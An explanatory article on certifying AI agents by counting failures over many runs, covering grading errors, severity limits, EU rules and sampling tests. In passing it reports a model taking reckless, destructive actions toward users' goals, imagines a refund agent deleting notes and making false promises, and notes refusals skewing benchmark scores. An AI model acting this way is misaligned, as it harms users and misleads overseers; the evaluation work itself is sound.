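# Approving AI agents on outcome statistics when their individual actions cannot be predicted

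## Predicting outcomes without predicting actions

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task by choosing its own actions. It looks things up, edits files, sends messages and places orders until it finishes or gives up. Before a company or a public body uses an agent for real work, somebody has to approve it. Nobody can forecast what a capable agent will do at each step, so the approver cannot base the decision on such a forecast. But people can run the agent on many tasks and count the failures, much as a factory inspects a sample of parts before accepting a delivery. Approving an agent on outcome statistics means basing the decision on that count, without explaining the individual steps.

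Chess engines are the standard example of a system whose results are easier to foresee than its actions. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know which move it would play next. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an encyclopedia article on AI alignment, argues that they could not have known, because a person who could predict every move could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. Yet the programmers knew what the program was searching for, and they expected it to win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, calls this Vingean uncertainty: an observer facing a sufficiently capable agent becomes less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the final result. The term is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who ran into the problem of predicting a smarter mind when he wanted to write about a human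 with amplified intelligence.

Being unable to predict a player's moves is not by itself a reason to expect that player to win. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined assigning a probability to each move Kasparov might make in every position, then having a computer choose moves at random with those probabilities. His forecasts for the two players would be the same on every turn, yet he would easily beat the random player and lose badly to Kasparov. A move he considered unlikely would probably mean that Kasparov had seen something he missed, but from the random player it would probably be a blunder.

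Two players' moves can be equally hard to predict even when one player is far more likely to lose. Suppose a game contains 20 positions in which two moves look equally good to an observer, but one of them loses. The observer gives each move a probability of 1/2, whoever is playing. A player who chooses at random avoids all 20 losing moves with probability (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. An engine that can tell the moves apart avoids them every time. The 50-50 forecast describes how the random player chooses, but for the engine it reflects only the observer's inability to tell which move loses.

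Outcomes can be predictable when actions are not, but only if something makes the outcomes regular. Skill directed at a goal can do this, and so can other things. Readers of *Belief in Intelligence*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, brought up the pinball, which ends in the hole at the bottom whatever path it takes, and the thermostat, which holds a room at 20°C although nobody can say when the heating will switch on. A commenter on *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* offered the coin, whose share of heads over many tosses will be close to half although no single toss is predictable. The coin is the most useful example here because its results are predictable only over many tosses, whereas a strong engine's result against a weak player is predictable in each game. Outcome statistics require only regularity over many runs, and they give only a probability for the next one.

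### Why an agent's actions are hard to predict

Some of the unpredictability comes from chance. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs should be identical, but in practice they can differ. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring the cultural values of language models, cites an experiment in which the company Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. According to the company's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), the main cause is that servers process requests in batches whose size varies with the load. With software whose results do not depend on batch size, all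 1,000 completions were identical.

Small differences of this kind affect the results. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task, at temperature zero where that setting was available, and found that agents able to solve a task often failed it on another attempt. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compares ten evaluations of each configuration and concludes that a gain of three percentage points on a single evaluation could be noise. An agent therefore has a probability of failing a given task, and testers need repeated runs to estimate it.

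Much of the variation in agents' actions is harmless. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order (an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1) and varied more in the details they filled in (0.69). Variation in the details was not significantly related to failure, but variation in the sequence of tools was. Agents got 90.2% of runs right when their sequences were stable and 61.2% when they were less stable. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because a run counted as correct only if the agent had called every tool the task required. Still, a tester who compared each run with a script would have recorded many harmless deviations.

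Even without randomness, an agent would be hard to predict, because nobody can work out its behaviour from the network's numerical weights. Attempts to do so with full rigour are at an early stage. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) presents machine-checked explanations at the scale of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, but they cover only one behaviour, closing quotation marks, and apply to a specially constructed artifact rather than the model's own mechanism. While the internals remain opaque, a tester cannot assume that an agent will treat two situations alike because they look alike to a person. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models coped well with simulated tool failures, but many did worse when the same instruction was reworded.

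The remedy is to test more kinds of tasks, not only to repeat the same ones. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits models' errors into bias, the errors a model makes consistently, and variance, the errors that come and go between runs. The longer the models reasoned and acted, the larger the share of variance became, which is a reason to repeat long tasks. But if a test leaves out a kind of task, repeating the others won't reveal a consistent error on it. The list of things to test for may also be incomplete, because training can give a system capabilities that nobody expected, as *Keep the Future Human* (2023) points out.

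An agent's actions can also be hard to predict because it is more skilled than the observer, as when a chess player faces a stronger opponent. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) claims that no person can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even knowing its goals. The proof, which appears in short form in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), is by contradiction. Someone who could predict all the system's decisions could make the same decisions, and would then be as smart as a system that is by definition smarter than any person. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts the same claim to prediction without the aid of a machine. This restriction matters because a copy of a program can be used to predict the program, and running a copy is roughly what a test does. The proof also does not apply to predictions of rates, and *On Controllability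 of AI* grants that statistical analysis can do better than chance.

A tester who is less skilled than the agent cannot grade its individual moves. A weak player grading Deep Blue would mark a winning queen sacrifice as a blunder. The tester needs an outcome that is easier to check than to produce, such as checkmate or an account that balances. Where no such check exists, the count of failures is only as reliable as the judgement of whoever counts them.

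### Theories of aims and records of results

Yudkowsky bases his confidence that Kasparov will win on a theory of what Kasparov wants. In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, he compares it to a ride to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict a single turn but can predict the arrival, wherever the ride begins, given that the driver wants the passenger to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the streets. One commenter on the essay based the prediction more simply on Kasparov's track record, which shows that he can beat all ordinary masters. The commenter wrote that "knowing that he can, we can predict that he will."

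The two grounds apply to different ranges of situations. A sound theory of a system's aims extends to situations nobody has tried. Deep Blue's programmers had such a theory because they had written the criterion by which the program ranked positions. For an agent built on a language model, training shapes the criterion, and people have to infer it. Even a correct theory predicts only the outcomes that the aim covers. *What is Vingean uncertainty?*, an explainer from the education project AISafety.info, warns that an observer who is sure a system will reach its goal may still be unable to foresee side effects, such as the friend running red lights on the way to the airport.

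A record of results needs no theory, and it will include the red lights if somebody counts them. But it applies less widely than a theory, because it covers only the conditions in which the runs took place. Applying it to other conditions requires assuming that the results would be similar. An outcome certificate is a statement, based on such a record, that a system's failure rate is below a specified limit under specified conditions of use, at a specified confidence level.

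### Why not a proof, or a review of every action

A proof would be stronger than any record. Formal verification proves that a network behaves correctly for every input in a specified region (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*), whereas a test checks one input. But verification is hard to scale. For networks made of ReLUs, a common and very simple kind of unit, the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm handles every case in polynomial time. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) call the verification of neural networks an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The largest network in their competition had about 138 million parameters. A benchmark for transformers, the architecture behind language models, used two image classifiers with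 under 80,000 parameters each, which its designers deliberately kept shallow and narrow. The task was to prove that a classifier's answer stays the same when every pixel shifts by at most 1/255.

Language makes verification harder because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 inputs of ten tokens. A verifier that can only query the model must in the worst case try them all, according to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026). Proofs remain possible for domains that have enough structure to describe in a compact formula, but the set of things a customer might type does not. Often there is also no definite property to prove. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that general-purpose systems lack a specification to verify them against, and recommends predicting indicators such as performance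 and safety instead of full behaviour.

Reviewing every action also fails because people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a vendor replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers caught it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, and the testers had no projects of their own at stake, so they may have been more careless than people at work. These caveats less easily explain the decline over a session. Even an attentive reviewer would still have trouble judging some actions, as a weak chess player does with a queen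 sacrifice.

### The parts of an outcome certificate

Suppose an online shop wants to let an agent handle refunds. A complete certificate would fix six things.

| Part | For the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Trial | One refund request, from the customer's first message to the closing of the case |
| Definition of failure | The agent pays a wrong amount, pays the wrong person or discloses another customer's data |
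| Operational profile | The past year's mix of requests: 95% routine, 5% disputed |
| Rate limit | Fewer than 1 failure per 100 requests |
| Confidence level | 95% |
| Period of validity | Six months, or until the shop changes the model, its instructions or its tools |

The operational profile is the easiest part to leave out, but the failure rate means little without it. If a share w of the requests is disputed, the overall failure rate is (1 − w) times the rate on routine requests plus w times the rate on disputed ones. If the agent fails on 0.5% of routine requests and 10% of disputed ones, and 5% of requests are disputed, the overall rate is 0.975%, just inside the limit. If a bad batch of shoes raises the disputed share to 20%, the overall rate rises to 2.4%, even though the agent has not changed. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives a similar example of six imaginary self-driving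 systems that all have an average performance of 62.5% but fail in different combinations of fog and winding road.

Applying a failure rate measured in testing to real use requires a transport assumption, namely that the rate also holds in deployment. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of statistical certificates for agents on multi-step tasks, acknowledges in its impact statement that the certificates hold only under modelling and transport assumptions that audits do not test.

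The confidence level is the part people most often misread. It is easiest to explain for independent trials, where the result of one trial does not change the probability of failure in another. Coin tosses are independent, and random draws from a large factory lot nearly are. The probability that all the trials succeed is then the product of their individual probabilities of success. If 5% of the parts in a lot are defective, an inspector who draws 20 parts finds no defect with probability 0.95^20, about 36%, so a clean sample of 20 is weak evidence that the defect rate is below 5%. For 60 parts, the probability is about 4.6%. Suppose the inspector draws 60 parts and declares the defect rate to be below 5% if all of them are sound. For any lot with a defect rate of 5% or higher, this rule produces a false declaration less than one time in 20, which is what 95% confidence means.

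It is a property of the rule and does not give the probability that the lot on the bench is good. Suppose every lot from this supplier has a defect rate of 6%. A clean sample of 60 then turns up about 2.4% of the time, so the inspector rarely declares a lot good, but he is wrong whenever he does. To calculate the probability that a particular lot is good, he would also have to know what defect rates this supplier's lots usually have.

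Testers also assume that their samples are independent, and they can violate this assumption without noticing. If all 60 parts an inspector checks were made with the same worn tool, the inspector has in effect examined one tool. Similarly, running an agent 60 times on the same refund request gives a fair estimate of how often it fails on that request, but almost no information about how it will handle the next customer's request.

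## Defining failure and setting an acceptable rate

A certificate covers only the outcomes that somebody scores. Suppose the refund agent avoids the three failures its certificate covers, but deletes old notes from customers' files when the notes confuse it, or calms angry customers by promising discounts that the shop does not offer. Each of those runs would still be scored as a success, and another thousand runs would not change this, because nobody is counting deleted notes or false promises.

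Real agents have side effects of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. If the user gets the desired result, a test that scores only the result will record a success. A tester can catch some side effects by comparing the shop's records before and after each run and counting every change the task did not require. This would reveal the deleted notes, but somebody would also have to read the messages to find the promised discounts.

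### What to count

An agent that takes 40 steps to handle a refund, and goes wrong on one step in 4,000, fails on about one request in 100. Its supplier could truthfully advertise a failure rate of 0.025% or 1%, depending on whether it counts steps or requests. The acceptable failure rate therefore has to use the same unit as the measured one.

The tester also has to decide when to close each case. A customer who received too little may complain three weeks later, and the complaint won't count if the case was closed after a day. Some testers leave out work with delayed results. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from 240 freelance projects, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and web games, each with a professional's finished work. The test excludes jobs whose results take time to judge, such as improving a site's search ranking, and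 jobs that require talking to the client. This made scoring manageable, but the index doesn't measure performance on those jobs.

Refusals are harder to classify, because an agent that declines a task does no damage but leaves the work undone. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Across several benchmarks, the model ranked at or near the top when an older model answered the questions it refused, but dropped significantly when evaluators scored refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. The same question arises whenever the refund agent passes a case to a human clerk. If a handover counts as a success, an agent can achieve a perfect record by handing over every case, so the certificate should also state the handover rate.

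Partial credit can also hide failure. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye report in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the points on average. Yet none of the six models in Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), including the leaders' successors, met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Both results can be true because an agent can get two-thirds of every task right and never produce anything usable, so a failure rate requires a pass mark. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy the items and still look unprofessional. They instead asked graders whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's.

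### Errors in the grading

Suppose a grader catches 80% of failures and never marks a good run as a failure. If the agent fails at a rate p, the tester records failures at a rate of 0.8p. If a test with no recorded failures puts an upper bound of 1% on the recorded rate, the upper bound on the true rate is 1% divided by 0.8, or 1.25%.

The correction is small, but it is valid only if the tester knows what share of failures the grader catches. The tester can estimate that share by planting known failures among the runs. The correction also assumes that the grader misses all kinds of failure about equally often. A grader who notices every wrong amount but no data leaks might catch 80% of failures overall, and a clean test would be no evidence about leaks.

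An estimate of the catch rate can also go out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automated judge with this problem. The center, which developed the Remote Labor Index with Scale AI, tuned the judge until its overall pass rate on four older models matched that of human graders, about 3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of the projects by a newer model, GPT-5.5, nearly three times the 6.25% that humans passed. For Claude Opus 4.8, the judge passed 18.8% and humans passed 8.33%. Even if the judge passed every GPT-5.5 project that humans passed, it must also have accepted about 12% of the model's bad work, which means it caught at most 88% of the failures.

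For one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was malformed. A grader has to open the 3D file and inspect it to notice this. The Center for AI Safety attributes the judge's errors to this kind of work, which requires operating professional software, a task the agents under test also do badly. The judge still ranked the agents in nearly the right order, so it can help compare them, but an approver needs the rate itself.

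Human graders need checking too. Mazeika and colleagues had three people grade each project, took the majority verdict and reported 94.4% agreement between graders. But when nearly every project fails, graders can agree this often by chance. Two graders who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The reported agreement is therefore weak evidence that the graders could recognise the few good projects.

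Graders can also raise false alarms. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of good runs, a flawless agent will appear to fail 1% of the time. When failures are rare, this error is easy to correct, because somebody can re-examine every flagged run. Missed failures are harder to find, because they are among the thousands of runs that the grader marked as successes.

### Severity and expected loss

A single failure rate gives a $15 mistake the same weight as a database leak. In an invented example, a refund agent fails on 0.7% of requests, which is within its 1% limit.

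| Kind of failure | Failures per 10,000 requests | Average loss per failure | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | 60 | $15 | $900 |
| Wrong person paid | 9 | $120 | $1,080 |
| Customer database leaked | 1 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| All failures | 70 | $2,885 | $201,980 |

The expected loss is about $20 per request, and 99% of it comes from the one failure in 70 that is a leak. An agent that got the amount wrong on 2% of requests, but made no worse errors, would exceed the limit while costing the shop only 30 cents per request. Measuring losses in the test would probably not reveal this difference, because a test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing no leak, and without one the first agent's losses would average about 20 cents per request.

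The usual approach is to set a separate limit for each level of severity. Manufacturers in established product sectors define such levels as part of their risk assessment, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The shop might allow one wrong amount in 100 requests but only one leak in a million. A test of 1,000 runs without a failure would then support the first limit but be far too small to support the second.

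Successes differ in value as well. In the first results from the Remote Labor Index, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1% of the projects, but Grok 4's were worth $858 and Sonnet's $1,280.

### Ways of setting the limit

Aviation sets an absolute limit of one failure in a billion flight hours for functions as critical as flight control. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, a proposal for certifying AI systems, stress that this number came from decades of expert deliberation and could not have come from engineering alone. They compare it to a speed limit. Drivers who obey the limit can still crash, and society accepts those crashes because people also want to get around. With an absolute number, everyone knows before the test what result would count as a failure. This is much less clear when the limit is stated in words. For example, Anthropic's assessment of Claude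 Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", and it is hard to imagine a count of failures that would contradict this.

An approver can instead require the agent to do at least as well as the people who do the job now. The robotaxi company Waymo makes this kind of comparison between its crash rates and human drivers'. This standard makes sense when the alternative is a human clerk, who also makes mistakes. But it requires a human failure rate, measured with the same definition of failure on the same mix of tasks, and few employers have one. If the shop discovers clerks' errors only when customers complain, but checks every refund in the agent's test, the clerks will look better than they are. An agent can also fail as rarely as a clerk and still do more harm, because a clerk who handles one file at a time is unlikely to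 leak the whole database.

Weighing costs against benefits gives a break-even failure rate, equal to the saving per task divided by the average loss per failure. Suppose the agent saves the shop $3.50 per request compared with a clerk who makes no mistakes. If the only failures are wrong amounts at $15 each, the shop comes out ahead until the agent fails on 23% of requests. With the average loss in the table, $2,885, the break-even rate is 0.12%. The rate depends almost entirely on the estimated cost of the rarest failure, the figure the shop is least sure of. The calculation also leaves out who bears the harm, and few customers would be content with a shop that gets nearly one refund in four wrong. A cost-benefit balance is most useful for frequent, small errors whose cost the shop can look up, and it is more honest to set an absolute number for leaks.

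### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to show that their systems are accurate enough, but does not specify how accurate they must be. The standard in the European Commission's *Recital 74* is "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity", judged by the system's purpose and the state of the art. The provider must also state the level of accuracy and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use, under a provision that Davenport quotes in *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act*. A provider that declares a 3% failure rate has met the duty to declare one, but that does not settle whether 3% is appropriate.

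The technical standards meant to fill in such details are unfinished. The European standard *AI Risk Management* (2026), prEN 18228, was still a draft in May 2026. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, lists a standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, as under development and expects it to become the basis for evaluating systems once the EU adopts it. Levy and Perl reviewed European, American and Chinese rules and concluded in April 2026 that no major framework sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

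### A public limit and a statistical test

Levy and Perl propose to close this gap in two stages. A regulator first sets the acceptable failure probability and the domain, meaning the range of input variation the system must tolerate. The developer then runs a statistical tool, and the system passes only if the tool's upper bound on the failure rate does not exceed the regulator's limit. Separating the stages leaves the value judgement about acceptable failure to the regulator and prevents anyone from adjusting the limit after seeing the results.

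Levy and Katz (2021) introduced RoMA, a tool for testing classifiers. These are networks that choose among a fixed set of labels and give each label a confidence score. RoMA starts with one image and makes, say, 1,000 randomly altered copies, each within a set distance of the original. For every copy, it records the highest score the network gives to any wrong label. A copy counts as a failure if this score exceeds a threshold such as 60%. Levy and Katz don't count wrong answers below the threshold because they think a system with such low confidence should warn its operator.

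RoMA fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to the scores and calculates how much of the curve lies above the threshold, rather than simply counting the copies that exceed it. In one example, the scores averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 was about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, which implies that about 4% of altered copies would fail.

RoMA uses the curve to estimate failures too rare to appear in the sample, so its estimate depends on the scores being normally distributed. Suppose the threshold lies six standard deviations above the average, which implies about one failure in a billion on the curve. Suppose also that one altered copy in 10,000 triggers a separate fault and gets a high wrong score. A sample of 1,000 copies has a 90% chance of containing none of these. The scores in it would look normal, and RoMA's estimate of the failure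 rate would be 100,000 times too low. Levy and Perl acknowledge that missing a narrow fault could lead to false certification, and they call the reliance on normality the most critical threat to their framework.

Scores often fail the test for normality. Levy and Katz found normal scores for only 1,282 of 10,000 images. When scores fail, RoMA rescales them with a power function, tests them again and gives no result if they still fail. With this step it returned results for 82% of queries in one experiment and 90% in another. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, applied it to two small language models that label sentences as positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores were normal for 82% of sentences with one model and 75% with the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores were not normal even after rescaling, although the estimates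 came close to an exact count. For such cases, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the domain to variations that give normal scores, such as word substitutions. But customers make typing errors, which a certificate for the narrower domain would not cover.

A second tool, gRoMA, extends the result from single images to a whole category by averaging RoMA's scores. In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) bound the error of this average with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample's average is likely to be from the true average when all values lie in a known range. They tested 100 images per category and put the chance of an error above five percentage points at less than 0.16%. This figure depends on their assumption that the scores stay within five standard deviations of the average. With only the assumption that the scores lie between 0 and 1, the inequality gives an upper limit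 of 61% on that chance. Showing a failure rate of one in a billion this way, at 99% confidence, would take more than two billion billion images.

gRoMA also skips any image that the network mislabels before alteration. The network in the experiment had an accuracy of 93.7%, so it mislabelled 6.3% of ordinary test images, yet its robustness scores were all above 99.5%. Levy and Perl illustrate their framework with an emergency braking system and likewise start from pictures in which the system has correctly detected a pedestrian. A car that overlooked some pedestrians entirely could pass. They report no measurements for this case, so it shows how the procedure would run and leaves open whether any real system could meet the limit.

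RoMA cannot be applied to an agent, because a completed refund does not come with a confidence score for every wrong way of handling it. An approver can still adopt the first stage, with its public limit and fixed domain, and then count failures.

### A floor on success for open-ended work

A limit of one failure in 100, let alone one in a billion, makes sense only for work that agents nearly always get right. Agents still fail at most freelance projects. When the Remote Labor Index appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of projects to the standard of the paid professional. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. By November 2026, the model described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* had the best score, 41.3%, about twice that of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. It still failed on 58.7% of projects. For such work, an approver has to ask whether the agent succeeds often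 enough to be worth trying.

A client could give every project to the agent first, have somebody check the result, and hire a professional if it is not good enough. This saves money if the agent's success rate times the professional's price exceeds the cost of running the agent and checking its work. The projects in the index cost $633 on average. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, and a check by one of the index's graders took about 11 minutes, or perhaps $10 of somebody's time. If the agent spends its whole budget, its success rate must exceed 160/633, or about 25%. Fable 5's rate is too low, but Fable 5.2's would be high enough at the same cost. This estimate assumes that agents succeed as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones, but the 2.5% of projects that Manus completed successfully accounted for only 1.2% of the total value.

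The calculation also assumes that the check catches every bad result. The automated judge can have caught at most 88% of GPT-5.5's bad results. With a check that catches 88%, a client using an agent with a 41.3% success rate would accept about seven bad projects for every 41 good ones, so about one accepted project in seven would be a failure. A client who intends to build from the floor plans needs a limit on the failure rate among accepted projects.

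## How many test runs an approval needs

Acceptance sampling developed around products that nobody could test in full. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of bullets in the Second World War. Firing every bullet in advance would have left the military with none to ship, but skipping tests altogether could have sent faulty ones to the battlefield. The solution was to fire a random sample from each lot, count the failures, and accept or reject the whole lot on that count.

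Harold Dodge and Harry Romig worked out much of the method at Bell Labs. They developed their sampling tables in the early 1930s and published them in 1940 (American Society for Quality, *Harold F. Dodge*). The US military issued its own sampling plans during World War II as Military Standard 105. In 1995 it cancelled the standard and switched to civilian standards that had evolved from it (Cook 2022, *Military Standard 105*).

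The simplest sampling plan specifies how many items to inspect and the most defects the sample can contain for the lot to pass. An approver can use the same plan for an agent, with tasks as the items and failed tasks as the defects.

### The zero-failure test

Suppose the online shop wants to show, at 95% confidence, that its refund agent fails on fewer than 1% of requests. Under the strictest plan, the shop rejects the agent after a single failure, so it only has to work out how many trials the agent must pass.

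An agent with failure rate p gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The shop wants an agent right at the limit to manage this with a probability of at most 1 − C, where C is the confidence level. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest sufficient number of trials:

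n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

With C = 0.95 and p = 0.01, the formula gives 2.9957/0.01005 = 298.1, so the shop needs 299 clean trials. An agent with a failure rate above 1% is even less likely to pass, so the same number of trials is enough for every agent the shop wants to keep out.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the formula simplifies to n ≈ 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. After n runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n. A supplier who demonstrates an agent 30 times without a failure has shown only that it fails less than about 10% of the time.

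Raising the confidence level adds far fewer trials than lowering the limit. Going from 95% to 99% confidence with a 1% limit raises the number of trials from 299 to 459, while lowering the limit to 0.1% at 95% confidence raises it to 2,995.

### Good agents that fail the test

Suppose the agent fails on only 0.1% of requests, a tenth of the limit. The probability that it completes 299 trials without a failure is 0.999^299, or about 74%. Since one failure is enough for rejection, the shop would reject this agent about one time in four.

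The shop can allow one failure if it runs a longer test. An agent at the limit then passes with probability (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1), the chance of at most one failure in n trials. With p = 0.01, this falls below 5% at 473 trials. The good agent passes this test about 92% of the time.

An operating characteristic curve shows the chance of passing for every possible true failure rate. Some points on the curves for the two tests are:

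| True failure rate | Passes 299 trials, no failures allowed | Passes 473 trials, one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 86% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 76% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The consumer's risk, the chance of accepting an agent that is too bad, is the same for both tests. It is 5% for an agent whose failure rate is at the limit and less if its rate is higher. The producer's risk, the chance of rejecting an agent that is good enough, is 26% in the zero-failure test and 8% in the one-failure test for an agent with a true failure rate of 0.1%. An approver who quotes only a confidence level leaves out the producer's risk. ASQ credits Dodge and Romig with developing plans that specify both risks.

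An agent with a failure rate of 0.5% is well within the limit, yet it fails each test most of the time, so a failed test is weak evidence that an agent is over the limit. To have a 95% chance of passing the zero-failure test, an agent can fail on at most 0.017% of requests, about one-sixtieth of the limit. For the one-failure test, the maximum is 0.075%. Allowing two failures takes 628 trials and gives an agent with a 0.1% failure rate a higher chance of passing, 97%.

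### Changing the plan during the test

The shop has to choose one of these plans before it starts. Suppose it chooses 299 trials, sees one failure at trial 250, and decides to continue to 473 under the one-failure rule. Each plan on its own lets an agent at the limit pass 5% of the time. But that agent can now pass either with no failures in 299 trials or with one failure in the first 299 and none in the next 174. Its total chance of passing is 7.6%, so the shop no longer has 95% confidence.

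Repeating the test until the agent passes does more damage. An agent with a 1% failure rate passes the zero-failure test once in 20 attempts, so it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Failed attempts are short because each ends at the first failure. A supplier that keeps running the agent until it succeeds 299 times in a row will need about 1,900 trials on average. A company can also get a misleading pass without intending to deceive anyone. If it tests 20 versions of an agent, all with a 1% failure rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

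A zero-failure test can safely stop at the first failure, because the agent has already failed the test. Approving an agent before it finishes the planned trials lowers the confidence in the result. After 200 clean trials, the shop would have only 87% confidence that the agent's failure rate is below the limit, because an agent exactly at the limit would have a 13% chance of a clean record.

### Wald's sequential test

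A tester can check the results after every trial if the stopping rule accounts for the repeated checking. Stopping early saves money, because agent runs can be expensive. Bhardwaj (2026) estimates in *AgentAssay* that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so a 628-trial test would cost roughly $3,000 to $9,000. The statistician Abraham Wald devised such a rule, the sequential probability ratio test, during the Second World War.

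The shop first picks a failure rate it would be happy with, say 0.1%, and one it would not accept, say 1%. It also sets the risk it will tolerate of rejecting an agent with the first rate or approving one with the second, say 5% each. After every trial, it divides the probability of the results so far for an agent that fails 1% of the time by their probability for an agent that fails 0.1% of the time. This ratio starts at 1. A success multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, and a failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.001, or 10.

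The shop approves the agent once the ratio falls to 0.05/0.95, which is 1/19, and rejects it once the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, which is 19. While the ratio is between these values, the shop runs another trial. An agent that never fails is approved after 326 trials. A single failure adds 255 trials, because it multiplies the ratio by ten and it takes that many successes to cancel the increase. If a second failure occurs by trial 185, the shop rejects the agent.

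This rule remains valid under constant checking because every sequence of results that ends in approval is at least 19 times as probable for a 0.1% agent as for a 1% agent. For the 0.1% agent, the probabilities of all these sequences add up to at most 1, so the chance of approving the 1% agent is at most 1/19, or about 5%, no matter when each sequence ends.

The shop needs about 410 trials on average to reach a decision on an agent that fails 0.1% of the time, and about 250 for one that fails 1% of the time. A fixed-length test with comparable risks needs 628. The saving is smaller for an agent with a failure rate near 0.4%, because its failures and successes roughly cancel out in the likelihood ratio. A single test of such an agent can run well past 628 trials.

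### Pass, fail and inconclusive

Bhardwaj's AgentAssay framework checks whether an agent still works after somebody changes its instructions, tools or model. It runs the agent repeatedly on a scenario and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the agent's success rate. The verdict is a pass if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, a fail if all of it is below, and inconclusive otherwise.

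In one of Bhardwaj's examples, the required success rate is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. The lower end of the confidence interval is about 79% after 50 runs and 83% after 100, so the verdict is inconclusive both times. After 200 runs it is just above 85%, and the agent passes. The inconclusive verdict is useful because a plain pass-or-fail test would reject the agent after 50 runs without showing that there was too little evidence to decide. But if the tester responds to an inconclusive verdict by adding runs and recalculating the same interval, the actual confidence level falls below the stated one, as it did when the shop extended its test from 299 trials to 473.

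AgentAssay includes Wald's sequential test, which lets testers stop as soon as the results are clear enough to decide. In an example that separates a 90% success rate from 80%, a fixed-size test needs about 109 runs. The paper reports that Wald's test needs an average of 52 runs for the good agent and 34 for the bad one, although the paper's formula gives about 54 for each. By either count, Wald's test needs on average about half as many runs as the fixed-size test, or fewer.

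The experiments covered five models and three kinds of work (online shopping, customer support and writing code), with 7,605 trials that cost $227 in total. Wald's test stopped after 22 runs, 78% fewer than the 100 used by the fixed test. It stopped at 22 every time because the agents never failed, so these experiments could not show how often the method detects an agent that has become worse.

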